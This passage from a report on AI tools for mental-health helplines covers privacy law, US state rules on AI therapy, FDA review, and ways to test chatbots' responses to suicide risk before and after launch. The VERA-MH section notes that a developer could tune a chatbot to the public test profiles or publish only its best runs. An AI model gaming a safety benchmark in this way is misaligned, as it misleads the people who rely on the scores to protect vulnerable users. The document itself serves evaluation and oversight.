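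Other US rules fill only some of the gap. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp, but its powers generally don't extend to genuine charities. Crisis Text Line notes that its non-profit status also exempts it from the federal law on children's online privacy. The FDA doesn't regulate privacy, as AGG's *Paranoid Android* points out, although most of the public comments the agency received on AI mental-health devices raised the subject. State laws vary. ("Meeting the legal rules" covers Colorado's ban on implying confidentiality protections.)

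The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both charities and companies. It treats health data as a special category, which would normally include a message about suicidal thoughts. To use such a message, a service needs both a general legal basis and a specific exception for health data, such as explicit consent or care by professionals bound by secrecy. Another exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so a helpline can't rely on it for every chat.

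The GDPR requires a contract with any supplier that processes data for the service, and a risk assessment before any high-risk use begins. Sending chats to a supplier outside Europe requires further safeguards. Users can ask the service to delete their data, but it may keep what it needs for legal claims. The GDPR still applies to a chat after a code replaces the user's name if someone could work out who wrote it.

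India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for health data. A service may process personal data only with consent or for a use the Act permits, such as responding to a life-threatening medical emergency. Under rules published in November 2025, most duties start in May 2027, and services must keep certain logs for at least a year.

The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and usually requires a parent's verifiable consent, which could deter a teenager whose parents are the problem. In Shah and colleagues' data, 12% of clients whose age was known were under 18. The rules exempt some health professionals and mental-health establishments, so a volunteer helpline should check whether it qualifies.

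### A data plan for a small helpline

This plan is for an invented web-chat helpline for adults, with 40 volunteers, a supervisor on every shift and a tool that offers hints. The periods are suggestions, and a lawyer should check them against local rules.

| Field | Purpose | Who sees it | When the helpline deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname | Addressing the user | Volunteer, supervisor | With the messages |
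| Surname, date of birth | None | Nobody; the helpline doesn't ask | Not collected |
| IP address | Reconnecting a dropped chat; finding someone in immediate danger | Supervisor, in an emergency only | After 7 days |
| Exact location | Sending help | Volunteer, supervisor, emergency crew | With the incident file |
| Messages | The conversation, handover and complaints | Volunteer during the chat; supervisor afterwards | After 90 days |
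| Text sent to the model | Producing hints | The supplier's software | The supplier stores nothing |
| Hints, and what the volunteer did with them | Measuring how often volunteers catch faults | Supervisor, auditor | After 90 days; totals remain |
| Handover summary | Informing the next person | The person taking over | After 90 days |
| Alert record, without message text | Checking response times | Supervisor, auditor | After 2 years |
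| Incident file, with transcript, hints and model version | Investigating serious harm or a complaint | Two named people | 3 years after the case closes, or later if a court requires it |
| Access log | Finding staff who open chats without a reason | Data-protection lead | After 1 year |
| Monthly totals | Funding and staffing | Anyone, with groups smaller than 10 left out | Kept |

The helpline needs a similar plan for volunteers' data, because the hint records also show how each volunteer works. Crisis Text Line, for example, records its volunteers' conversations and their messages on its platform. The helpline should use its volunteer records for training and safety, and tell volunteers how long it keeps them.

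A user should be able to request deletion by typing one word in the chat, as Crisis Text Line allows. The software can then ask her to confirm, delete her messages and hint records, and tell her about anything it has to keep, such as an open incident file. It should also remind her that her device may still have a copy of the conversation.

Before launch, someone should test deletion with a test account. The tester can include an unusual phrase in a chat, request deletion, and then search for the phrase in the database, the backups, the error logs and the supervisor's email. Error logs often contain unplanned copies because software may save the message it was handling when it crashed.

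## Meeting the legal rules

Most US laws on AI in mental-health care limit what licensed therapists may do with a model or stop anyone without a licence from offering therapy. They contain little about volunteers. A service's legal position therefore depends on whether it resembles a licensed therapist using a model's drafts, an unlicensed volunteer using them, or a chatbot offered to the public.

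### Three cases in four states

The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (in force since August 2025), the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (in force since August 2026), and the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). Where an entry uses "probably" or "unclear", the law's wording is open to argument and a service needs a lawyer's opinion.

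| | Illinois | Nevada | Colorado | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed therapist using drafts | Messages about appointments allowed; supportive replies probably not, even with approval | Administrative tasks only | Supportive replies probably allowed if the therapist approves them during a live conversation | No specific rule |
| Unlicensed volunteer using drafts | Exempt if the service is peer support; otherwise unclear | No limit on the volunteer's use of AI; the vendor's position is unclear | Limits on use probably don't apply; limits on claims do | No specific rule |
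| Chatbot offered to the public | May not provide therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Nobody may offer one specifically programmed to provide professional care | Allowed, but nobody may present it as psychotherapy | Allowed, with rules on disclosure, data and advertising |
| AI recording of a therapy session | Written notice and consent | No consent rule in this Act | Written notice and consent | No consent rule in this chapter |
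| Main penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per violation for banned products and claims; professional discipline for therapists | Professional discipline; consumer-protection law for claims | Up to $2,500 per violation |

Other states have chosen different combinations. Tennessee only bans presenting AI as a therapist, according to a National Law Review (2026) comparison, while Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide psychotherapy.

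### When a therapist's approval is enough

Suppose a licensed therapist is chatting with the woman who wrote, "Nobody would notice if I wasn't here." A model drafts a kind reply that also asks about suicide, and the therapist reads it, changes a word and sends it.

This would probably break the law in Nevada. Therapists there may not use AI in connection with care they give directly to a patient, except for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising notes. The Act has no exception for a draft that the therapist has checked.

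Illinois law is harder to interpret. A therapist there may let AI generate a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. But the Act limits her use of AI to administrative and "supplementary" support, and neither may involve therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy. If AI drafts a message to a client, she could argue that she is the one communicating because she sends it, but a cautious service wouldn't rely on that argument.

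Illinois also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even with approval. Read literally, this ban may cover software that flags a client's message as suicidal. An Illinois therapy practice should get legal advice before it turns on a risk detector, even though it might be the product's most useful safety feature.

Colorado allows AI to join in therapeutic communication only if the therapist and the client are both actively taking part at the same time, so a later review doesn't count. A therapist who approves drafts during a live chat probably meets this test. Therabot's trial staff would not have met it, because they read each reply after the chatbot had sent it. Neither would a clinician who reads the transcript of a voice session the next morning. The rule is unclear for counselling by email, because the therapist and client are never present together.

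Utah's chapter covers only chatbots. It defines generative AI as working with "limited or no human oversight", so a tool whose drafts a therapist approves probably falls outside the chapter. The therapist's ordinary professional duties still apply.

### Where volunteers stand

The Illinois Act exempts peer support, but it defines peer supporters as people with lived experience of a mental-health condition or of recovery from substance use. They must also offer encouragement and guidance "without clinical intervention". A retired teacher who has trained for a helpline but has no such experience doesn't fit the definition.

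That teacher's legal position is uncertain even without AI. The Act reserves therapy for licensed professionals and defines it to include services that "improve" someone's mental health, which could describe an ordinary helpline chat. It explicitly exempts only religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. Legislators probably didn't intend to close volunteer helplines, though, since the Act's stated purpose includes respecting access to community-based support.

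In Illinois, a peer supporter who qualifies for the exemption may use AI drafts that a licensed therapist probably may not. This is odd because the therapist is better able to spot a bad draft. The exemption may also be harder to claim as the model does more. If the model writes most of the messages, someone could argue that the support no longer comes from a person with lived experience, and a draft that walks the user through a CBT exercise looks like clinical intervention. A peer service is therefore legally safer giving its supporters hints than complete drafts.

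Nevada's Act doesn't mention peer support or volunteers. Its limits on therapists' use of AI cover listed professions and people training for them, so they don't apply to ordinary volunteers. But nobody without a state credential may claim to be qualified to provide professional care, for instance by using the title "counselor". A helpline that calls its volunteers "crisis counselors" should consider using another title in Nevada, which would be a small change.

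Nevada's law is a bigger problem for the vendor of a drafting tool. It bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to give a user what would be professional care if a person provided it. If only the volunteer counts as the user, the tool gives advice rather than care, but the ban may apply if the person in distress counts as a user too. The Act protects tools that do administrative work for licensed providers, but has no similar clause for volunteers' tools.

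Colorado's limits on use apply to people who may lawfully provide psychotherapy, which probably excludes a volunteer who listens and refers people elsewhere. The bill as introduced would also have barred anyone except regulated professionals from offering psychotherapy, but the enacted text has no such clause. A commissioner should go by the statute rather than the account of its sponsors, the Colorado House Democrats, who say the law makes sure that a licensed professional delivers psychotherapy.

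**California's AB 1979 is the law that bears most directly on helper tools.** From 1 January 2027, it bars healthcare providers from using AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in work reserved for licensed professionals, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The ban could cover a clinic that gives lay counsellors AI drafts for therapy sessions. It probably wouldn't cover an independent helpline that isn't a healthcare provider and whose volunteers do nothing that requires a licence. Clinics that run task-sharing programmes in California have the most reason to seek advice before the law takes effect.

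### Claims, names and consent

Some laws regulate what a company calls its product as well as what the product does. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" with a notice in smaller type to treat everything the character says as fiction. In Nevada or Colorado, using that name could break the law even with the notice.

Colorado's rule on claims applies to everyone, including charities, and covers a system's interface and replies as well as its advertising. Nobody may imply that a licensed therapist has endorsed the AI's output, or that a user's data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. A button on a volunteer's screen marked "therapist-approved reply" could therefore break this rule, as could a chatbot reply such as "this stays between us".

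Nevada's ban on offering AI care covers only systems specifically programmed to provide it. ChatGPT was not programmed for this, so Nevadans can still confide in it, but OpenAI may not claim that it provides professional care. Colorado exempts wellness tools, including safety planning and lists of crisis services, if they don't diagnose or treat a disorder and carry a clear disclosure that they are no substitute for clinical care.

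Illinois and Colorado both require written consent before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session. The therapist must explain in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and the client must agree separately, since accepting general terms of use doesn't count. In Colorado, a client who refuses must still receive care, and the therapist needs to ask again only if the purpose or manner of use changes materially. The therapist must also give new clients written information about the limits on AI in psychotherapy.

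It is unclear whether sending a text chat to a model counts as recording or transcribing the session, because the chat is already a written record. A therapist can avoid the question by asking for consent at the first appointment. A helpline has no first appointment at which to ask, but the consent rules in these two Acts don't apply to most volunteers.

Utah requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before the first use, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers also have a defence against state charges of unlawful or unprofessional conduct if they meet the conditions reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*. To qualify, a supplier must file a written safety policy and follow it, involve licensed therapists in development, and have a procedure for responding to acute danger in real time. It must also test that the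 chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional.

That last condition is hard to meet, because the supplier would need to know how often therapy itself does harm. The defence also doesn't apply to a user's own claim for injury. Even so, the list of conditions would make a good starting point for a contract in any state.

### California's vetoed bill

California nearly adopted a law like those in Illinois and Colorado. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 in its final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

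The bill in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) would have limited AI in psychotherapy mainly to administrative and supplementary support. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve any AI-generated diagnosis, treatment plan or therapeutic decision, and any AI judgement of a client's emotions or of how urgently they needed care. The bill would also have banned advertising companion chatbots as therapy. It made an exception for chatbots that provide therapy directly, if the FDA had cleared them for that use and they complied with HIPAA.

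SB 903 defined peer support as Illinois does, but it defined psychotherapy more narrowly, as diagnosing or treating a disorder. A volunteer who only listened would therefore have faced less legal risk under it. The bill also protected professionals from discipline for a fault in a tool that their employer required and they couldn't control.

Newsom supported the bill's aim but found it too broad. In his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, he objected that it would restrict the tools clinicians could use, partly because even routine screening decisions would need "direct approval". He invited a narrower version. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, has said he will reintroduce the legislation, but there will be no successor bill until the new session opens on 7 December 2026.

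On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575. According to Holland & Knight, the bill would have stopped companies that build or deploy clinical AI from arguing that a professional's failure to override the AI was the real cause of the harm. The bill covered licensed professionals, not volunteers, but a volunteer with 20 seconds to approve a draft faces the same problem of being blamed for not overriding the AI. Newsom thought the bill's standard of proof was impractical and doubted that the labor commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such cases.

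He did sign AB 1979. Besides its rule on unlicensed staff, it requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement whenever AI output informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Companion-chatbot laws apply to products that people use for friendship or emotional support, whether or not anyone calls them therapy. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A tool that gives hints to volunteers on shift is unlikely to meet that definition.

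California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators to maintain a protocol against self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Operators must also remind users under 18 every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot, according to AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids’ access to AI chatbots* (2025). People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the review of existing law in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026).

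New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on suicidal thoughts and requires reminders for users of all ages. It leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

An operator can satisfy the referral rules by displaying a helpline number, but few people seem to call it. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger". California went further on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires companion-chatbot operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents if their child threatens self-harm (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). Operators must also have independent child-safety audits (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

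Colorado also passed a chatbot law in May 2026. According to BillTrack50 (2026), operators must disclose that the service is AI and report their crisis procedures each year to the attorney general's office, which will publish them. A commissioner could use those reports to compare vendors.

### The FDA and TEMPO

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A tool that only helps a volunteer phrase a reply may not be a device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals on treatment, as long as they can check the basis for its advice. That exemption doesn't cover software that gives the same advice to volunteers or patients.

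On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. It considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with depression, first on prescription and then in versions with less involvement from clinicians. At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. The committee gives the agency advice and can't authorise products itself. (The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 belongs to "Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards".)

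Taking part in TEMPO, the pilot through which Limbic launched Unpacked, is not FDA authorisation either. The FDA published the participants' names in July 2026 and agrees not to enforce some of its requirements during the pilot. A vendor in the pilot can truthfully say that the FDA selected its device, but the agency has not found the device safe and effective. A buyer should ask for the FDA authorisation number and treat the lack of one as a reason for closer supervision.

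Joining TEMPO may not satisfy state law. Nevada's ban has no exception for FDA-reviewed devices. TEMPO offers FDA "enforcement discretion", and Colorado exempts devices that have been granted it, but only if they don't diagnose or treat a disorder. Unpacked treats depression and anxiety, so it doesn't seem to qualify. It is unsettled whether federal law would override these state rules for a Medicare service. From January 2027, Colorado will also forbid health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, according to the National Law Review.

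The White House wants fewer state rules on AI, and its December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so a service should keep following state law until Congress or a court changes it.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act requires chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule fits chatbots that speak to users directly, but it is much less clear whether it applies when an AI tool drafts replies for a volunteer, because the user is writing to the volunteer and only the volunteer deals with the AI. A helpline that tells users about its drafting tool therefore probably does more than the Act requires.

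Whether software is a medical device in the EU depends on its intended purpose, as in the US. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an independent assessment before sale, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. When they do, the people overseeing such a system will need the training and authority to do so, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The high-risk list also includes systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, so it may cover software that decides which crisis-line user gets an answer first. Each member state sets its own rules on who may practise psychotherapy.

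The UK has no ban on AI therapy like those in Illinois and Nevada. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, also considers medical purpose, so a company that sells a chatbot to treat depression has to meet medical-device rules, while one that sells a wellbeing chatbot may not. UK law protects titles such as "clinical psychologist" but not "counsellor" or "psychotherapist". A UK volunteer helpline therefore has more legal freedom, and its users depend more on the helpline's own training and supervision.

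### Protection against access

Supporters of these laws want someone accountable for the care. The California associations that sponsored SB 903 argued that licensed therapists have training and clinical judgement, and answer to a board that can investigate complaints. They also argued that AI can't reliably detect subtle signs of a crisis. Some supporters also want to stop AI from displacing licensed professionals, which is a reasonable aim for a union but separate from patient safety.

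Opponents argue that the rules reduce patients' access to care. Robert Boykin of the industry group TechNet told the Los Angeles Times that every California county is short of behavioural-health workers, and that SB 903 would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools. California's hospital and medical associations said licensing law already prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy. The Reason Foundation warns in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment.

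The time mandatory review takes depends on what the clinician has to review. In a hypothetical clinic, approving a treatment plan takes five minutes, once per patient. Approving 40 chat replies at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes per conversation, which may be nearly as long as writing them. Reviewing 200 screening results a day at two minutes each takes almost seven hours.

Newsom's objection about screening is serious, but SB 903 had partly addressed it. AI could have given and scored a standard questionnaire, or advised someone to see a professional, without prior approval. It would have needed approval only for judgements about a patient's condition, or about how urgently they needed care and at what level. Because models judge urgency unreliably, approval of those urgency judgements is one of the approvals most worth requiring. A narrower bill could let software move a patient up the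 queue by itself but require a person to approve any decision that someone can safely wait.

The access argument is stronger against Nevada's ban, which removes chatbots built for therapy, even those monitored by clinicians, but leaves general chatbots that have no clinician. The Nevada and Illinois Acts also have no general exemption for research, whereas Colorado's allows studies overseen by an ethics board. A trial like Therabot's could therefore face legal problems in Nevada, although only such trials can show whether the ban prevents harm or blocks useful care.

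Neither side has said much about volunteers. Legislators could exempt helplines whose volunteers are trained, have a supervisor on duty and personally send every message, whether or not they have lived experience. The exemption would remove the uncertainty in Illinois without letting a company call its chatbot a peer supporter.

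## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Most laws on AI in mental-health care cover who must approve a message but don't limit how often a tool may get one wrong. A service therefore has to set its own pass marks, and it should write them down before it sees any results, so that bad ones are harder to explain away. It has no agreed standard to copy, since READI has no pass marks and Spring Health, in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), acknowledges that the field has no common definition of "safe enough".

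### Deciding what to test

Testers should judge a direct chatbot on whole conversations, because a reply that is harmless once can do harm when repeated to someone who is getting worse. They should judge a helper tool on the message the helper finally sends and what happens afterwards to the person who receives it.

A vendor's score for the model alone can mislead a buyer, because the volunteer can change what the model drafts. Suppose the draft advises the woman who wrote at one in the morning to get some rest, but the volunteer deletes it and asks her about suicide. The model has failed, but the service hasn't. The service does fail if the volunteer cuts a question about suicide that the model correctly included.

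A good message may still not help the user, so a service can also record whether she stayed in the chat, whether a handover reached a person, and how she rated her distress at the start and end. Many users won't give the final rating, and they may be the ones who felt worst, so the service should report how many did. Bucher, Egger and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental-health care in *It's Not Only Attention We Need* and found that most tested technical feasibility and only a few examined effects on treatment outcomes.

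### Five steps before full use

| Step | Direct chatbot | Helper tool | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted cases | Clinicians read the replies to several hundred written messages | Clinicians read the drafts; volunteers answer the same messages with and without the tool | No serious fault in any reply or sent message |
| Simulated users | A model plays the user for hundreds of messages | Volunteers use the tool in practice chats, with several open at once | Safeguards still work late in a conversation; volunteers catch enough faulty drafts |
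| Running unseen beside real chats | The chatbot writes single replies that nobody receives | The model writes suggestions that the volunteer doesn't see | Clinicians rate the output no worse than what volunteers sent |
| Small supervised launch | A clinician follows every conversation as it happens | A few experienced volunteers use it, one chat at a time | Every alert brings a person in time; no serious harm |
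| Comparison trial | Chance assigns users to the chatbot or to the help they would otherwise get | Chance assigns volunteers to work with or without the tool | Users do at least as well on an outcome chosen in advance |

In the first step, the service should send each test message several times, because a model may answer safely nine times and badly the tenth. It should then use simulated users to test whether the safeguards keep working over a long conversation. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people, as Bean and colleagues' trial showed, so success at this stage doesn't justify a launch.

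Silent running suits a helper tool much better than a direct chatbot. The volunteer's chat continues as usual, and clinicians can later compare each hidden suggestion with the message the volunteer sent. A chatbot, however, would have changed the conversation from its first reply onwards. Innolitics argues that this rules out both silent running and replaying old conversations for interactive devices. That goes slightly too far for a crisis service, which can still learn how the chatbot would answer the first sign of risk in a real user's words, though not how the rest of the conversation would go. Silent running also sends users' words to the model supplier, even though nobody receives the output, so the contract and the notice to users have to be in place before it starts.

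The supervised launch should test the staff as well as the software. A colleague can pose as a user at risk at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the shift, and time how long a staff member takes to join the conversation.

In a trial of a helper tool, randomising volunteers is better than randomising chats. A volunteer who uses the tool's drafts in one chat may repeat phrases from them in a later chat without the tool, which would hide part of the tool's effect.

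### VERA-MH

VERA-MH, a free, automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is suitable for the second step. Spring Health, a US mental-health company, led its development. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the May 2026 version in *VERA-MH*. One model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model judges the conversation.

The simulated users follow 100 profiles that clinicians have checked. Thirty describe someone at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The profiles also vary in age, isolation and how openly the person talks about suicide. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, of up to 30 turns each.

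The judge works through up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. It checks whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive and respects the limits of AI. It rates each of these five areas as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant. Because the judge answers specific questions, a developer can see which fault caused a low rating. Testing one provider costs about $220, so a small charity could afford to repeat the test after every update.

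The test has several gaps. Thirty turns is short compared with the months of conversation in some lawsuits, and the chatbot starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The profiles mainly reflect people in the US, and the test is only in English. It also judges only the chatbot's text, so a chatbot gets no credit for handing users over to staff outside the conversation, even if those staff are excellent.

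Anyone can read the code and the profiles, so a developer could tune a chatbot to them or publish the best of several runs. A commissioner should keep some private test cases as well.

Spring Health tested its own AI, which helps members prepare for a first therapy session. *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* (Mathew) reports a score of 76 out of 100, which rose to 82 after the company improved the support users receive while they wait for a clinician. The change was sensible, but Spring Health led the work on the test, built the product and reported the score. Belli and colleagues report a grid of 20 percentages instead of a single score. Buyers should ask for that grid, because a product can score well overall and still do badly in one area.

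### How far AI judges agree with clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues) checked an earlier version of VERA-MH against the ratings of six clinicians, all Spring Health employees. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. Four AI judges' agreement with the clinicians' majority view was between 0.77 and 0.82.

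That is good overall agreement, but the AI judges did worse on the most serious ratings. In 106 ratings, a majority of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, and the AI judges caught between 82 and 90 of these (77% to 85%). Running the same judge again would probably not catch the rest, because each judge gave nearly identical ratings when it repeated the task. A service should use more than one judge model and have clinicians read some of the conversations that the judges passed.

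Clinicians' ratings need calibration too. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". They should discuss such cases before the service relies on their ratings.

The ratings also showed that the chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a weakness that a test of risk detection alone would miss. Clinicians said the chatbot had failed to flag risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but in 144 (53%) they said it had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe.

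Clinicians found the simulated users only moderately convincing, typically rating the realism of their communication 3 out of 5. The users' openness about suicide matched their instructions in only 37% of ratings, so a profile designed to be guarded may not test how a chatbot handles a guarded person.

### Scores of recent models

Mpathic, a company that evaluates AI, built another test called mPACT. It uses 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score. GeekWire reports that GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies, though evaluators found it wasn't always proactive enough.

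The latest results come from CARE, a much smaller test by Rosebud, which makes an AI journal. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* covers 41 models, including these:

| Model | Critical failures in 50 replies | Total score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10 | 6.4 |
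| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20 | 2.4 |

Rosebud sent each model five single messages, ten times each, so the 50 replies amount to far fewer than 50 separate tests. Eleven of the 41 models failed exactly 10 times, as would happen if a model failed one message every time and passed the other four. The ranking is therefore little evidence of which model is safest overall, but it does show that a newer model can do worse than an older one from the same company. GPT-6 Astra failed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

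Suicide-response inventories are older tests designed for people. In the best-known one, the Suicidal Intervention Response Inventory, the test-taker reads remarks by a client in crisis, each with two possible replies, and rates how appropriate each reply is. The score measures how far those ratings are from an expert panel's. Models can take this test too, but rating a reply is easier than writing one. The format is more useful for volunteers, because they do something similar when they review a draft.

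### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a service reads *n* conversations and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

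| Clean conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But after 3,000 conversations without a serious failure, a service still can't rule out 200 such failures in 200,000 conversations, roughly the number the Indian hotline's counsellors have held using their drafting tool. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, or about 320 failures in 200,000 conversations.

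These limits assume that the reviewer detects every failure. If an AI judge reviewed the conversations and detected only 80% of serious failures, the limit after 3,000 conversations with no failures detected would be 0.125%, or 250 cases.

The makeup of the sample also matters. At the rate found on the Indian helpline, about 474 of the 3,000 conversations would involve suicidality, so the upper limit for that group would be about 0.6%. On a general chatbot where 0.15% of users are at risk, the 3,000 would include only four or five such people, and reviewers would learn almost nothing about their safety from a clean result. Reviewers should therefore oversample conversations with signs of risk. Running a simulated test 3,000 times with the same 100 profiles doesn't solve the problem, because the conversations aren't independent.

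A comparison trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious failures from 0.1% to 0.2%. The Therabot trial had 210 people in total. A trial can show whether users benefit, but finding rare harms requires continued monitoring after launch.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* to request public comments. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no requirements, as National Law Review notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

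The FDA proposes to assess a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Riskier devices would receive more regulatory scrutiny. Innolitics would class Limbic's Unpacked as a device that takes action under a professional's supervision and whose wrong outputs would have limited consequences. Innolitics thinks the consequences would be more serious if Unpacked accepted the patients it excludes, including people with suicidal thoughts.

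A chatbot can start a conversation by giving information and end it by telling the user what to do. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess risk over realistic conversations, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The agency also questions whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice less directive.

Safety also depends on who reads the output. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that a health professional may be better able to recognise a doubtful answer, while a patient may rely on it more. A volunteer falls somewhere between the two. Measuring how many faulty drafts helpers catch would give better evidence of their ability to spot errors than their job titles do.

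The FDA is considering a competency assessment before launch, inspired by how clinicians qualify. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* notes that nobody tests a clinician on every situation they might face. A device would similarly be benchmarked, perhaps with simulated patients, and then undergo clinical confirmation in realistic conditions.

The analogy is imperfect because a clinician who can explain the signs of suicide risk will usually act on them with a patient, while a model may identify the signs and still answer badly, as the JMIR audit found. An exam for a model should therefore test its conversations as well as its knowledge.

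The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is partly justified because no affordable test before launch can rule out rare harm. But the first users would bear the extra risk, and Innolitics isn't sure how the FDA would enforce the monitoring. This approach is fair only if someone reads enough conversations to notice harm quickly and has the power to stop the tool.

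Model suppliers might also be able to file information about their models with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file wouldn't authorise a model for any medical use. The company selling the device would still have to show that it is safe and effective.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) notes that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model suppliers, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber also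 wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, which would probably exclude many helper tools and leave helplines to check those tools themselves.

Legal commentators differ on how much would change. The "Break From The Past" article predicts the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the FDA is keeping its existing risk-based approach, and adds that the agency's digital health director is aiming for "formal policy guidance". A service that launches before that guidance is issued needs its own rules.

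### A monitoring sheet for both arrangements

This sheet covers two invented services: a volunteer chat service with a drafting tool, and a chatbot that speaks to users directly, with staff on duty. The alarm levels are starting points, and each service should adjust them after its supervised launch.

| Applies to | Measure | Denominator | Alarm level | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Messages that give dangerous detail, encourage suicide or declare someone at risk safe | All messages in the conversations staff review | 1 | Duty supervisor switches off the model; clinical lead investigates |
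| Both | Missed signs of risk | 200 random conversations a month that triggered no alert | 2 | Clinical lead changes the detector and reads more conversations |
| Both | Alerts that no person answers within two minutes | All alerts | 5% in a week, or 1 that nobody answers | Service manager changes the rota |
| Both | Users who feel worse at the end | Users who rate their distress at the start and end | A quarter above the rate during the supervised launch | Clinical lead reads those conversations |
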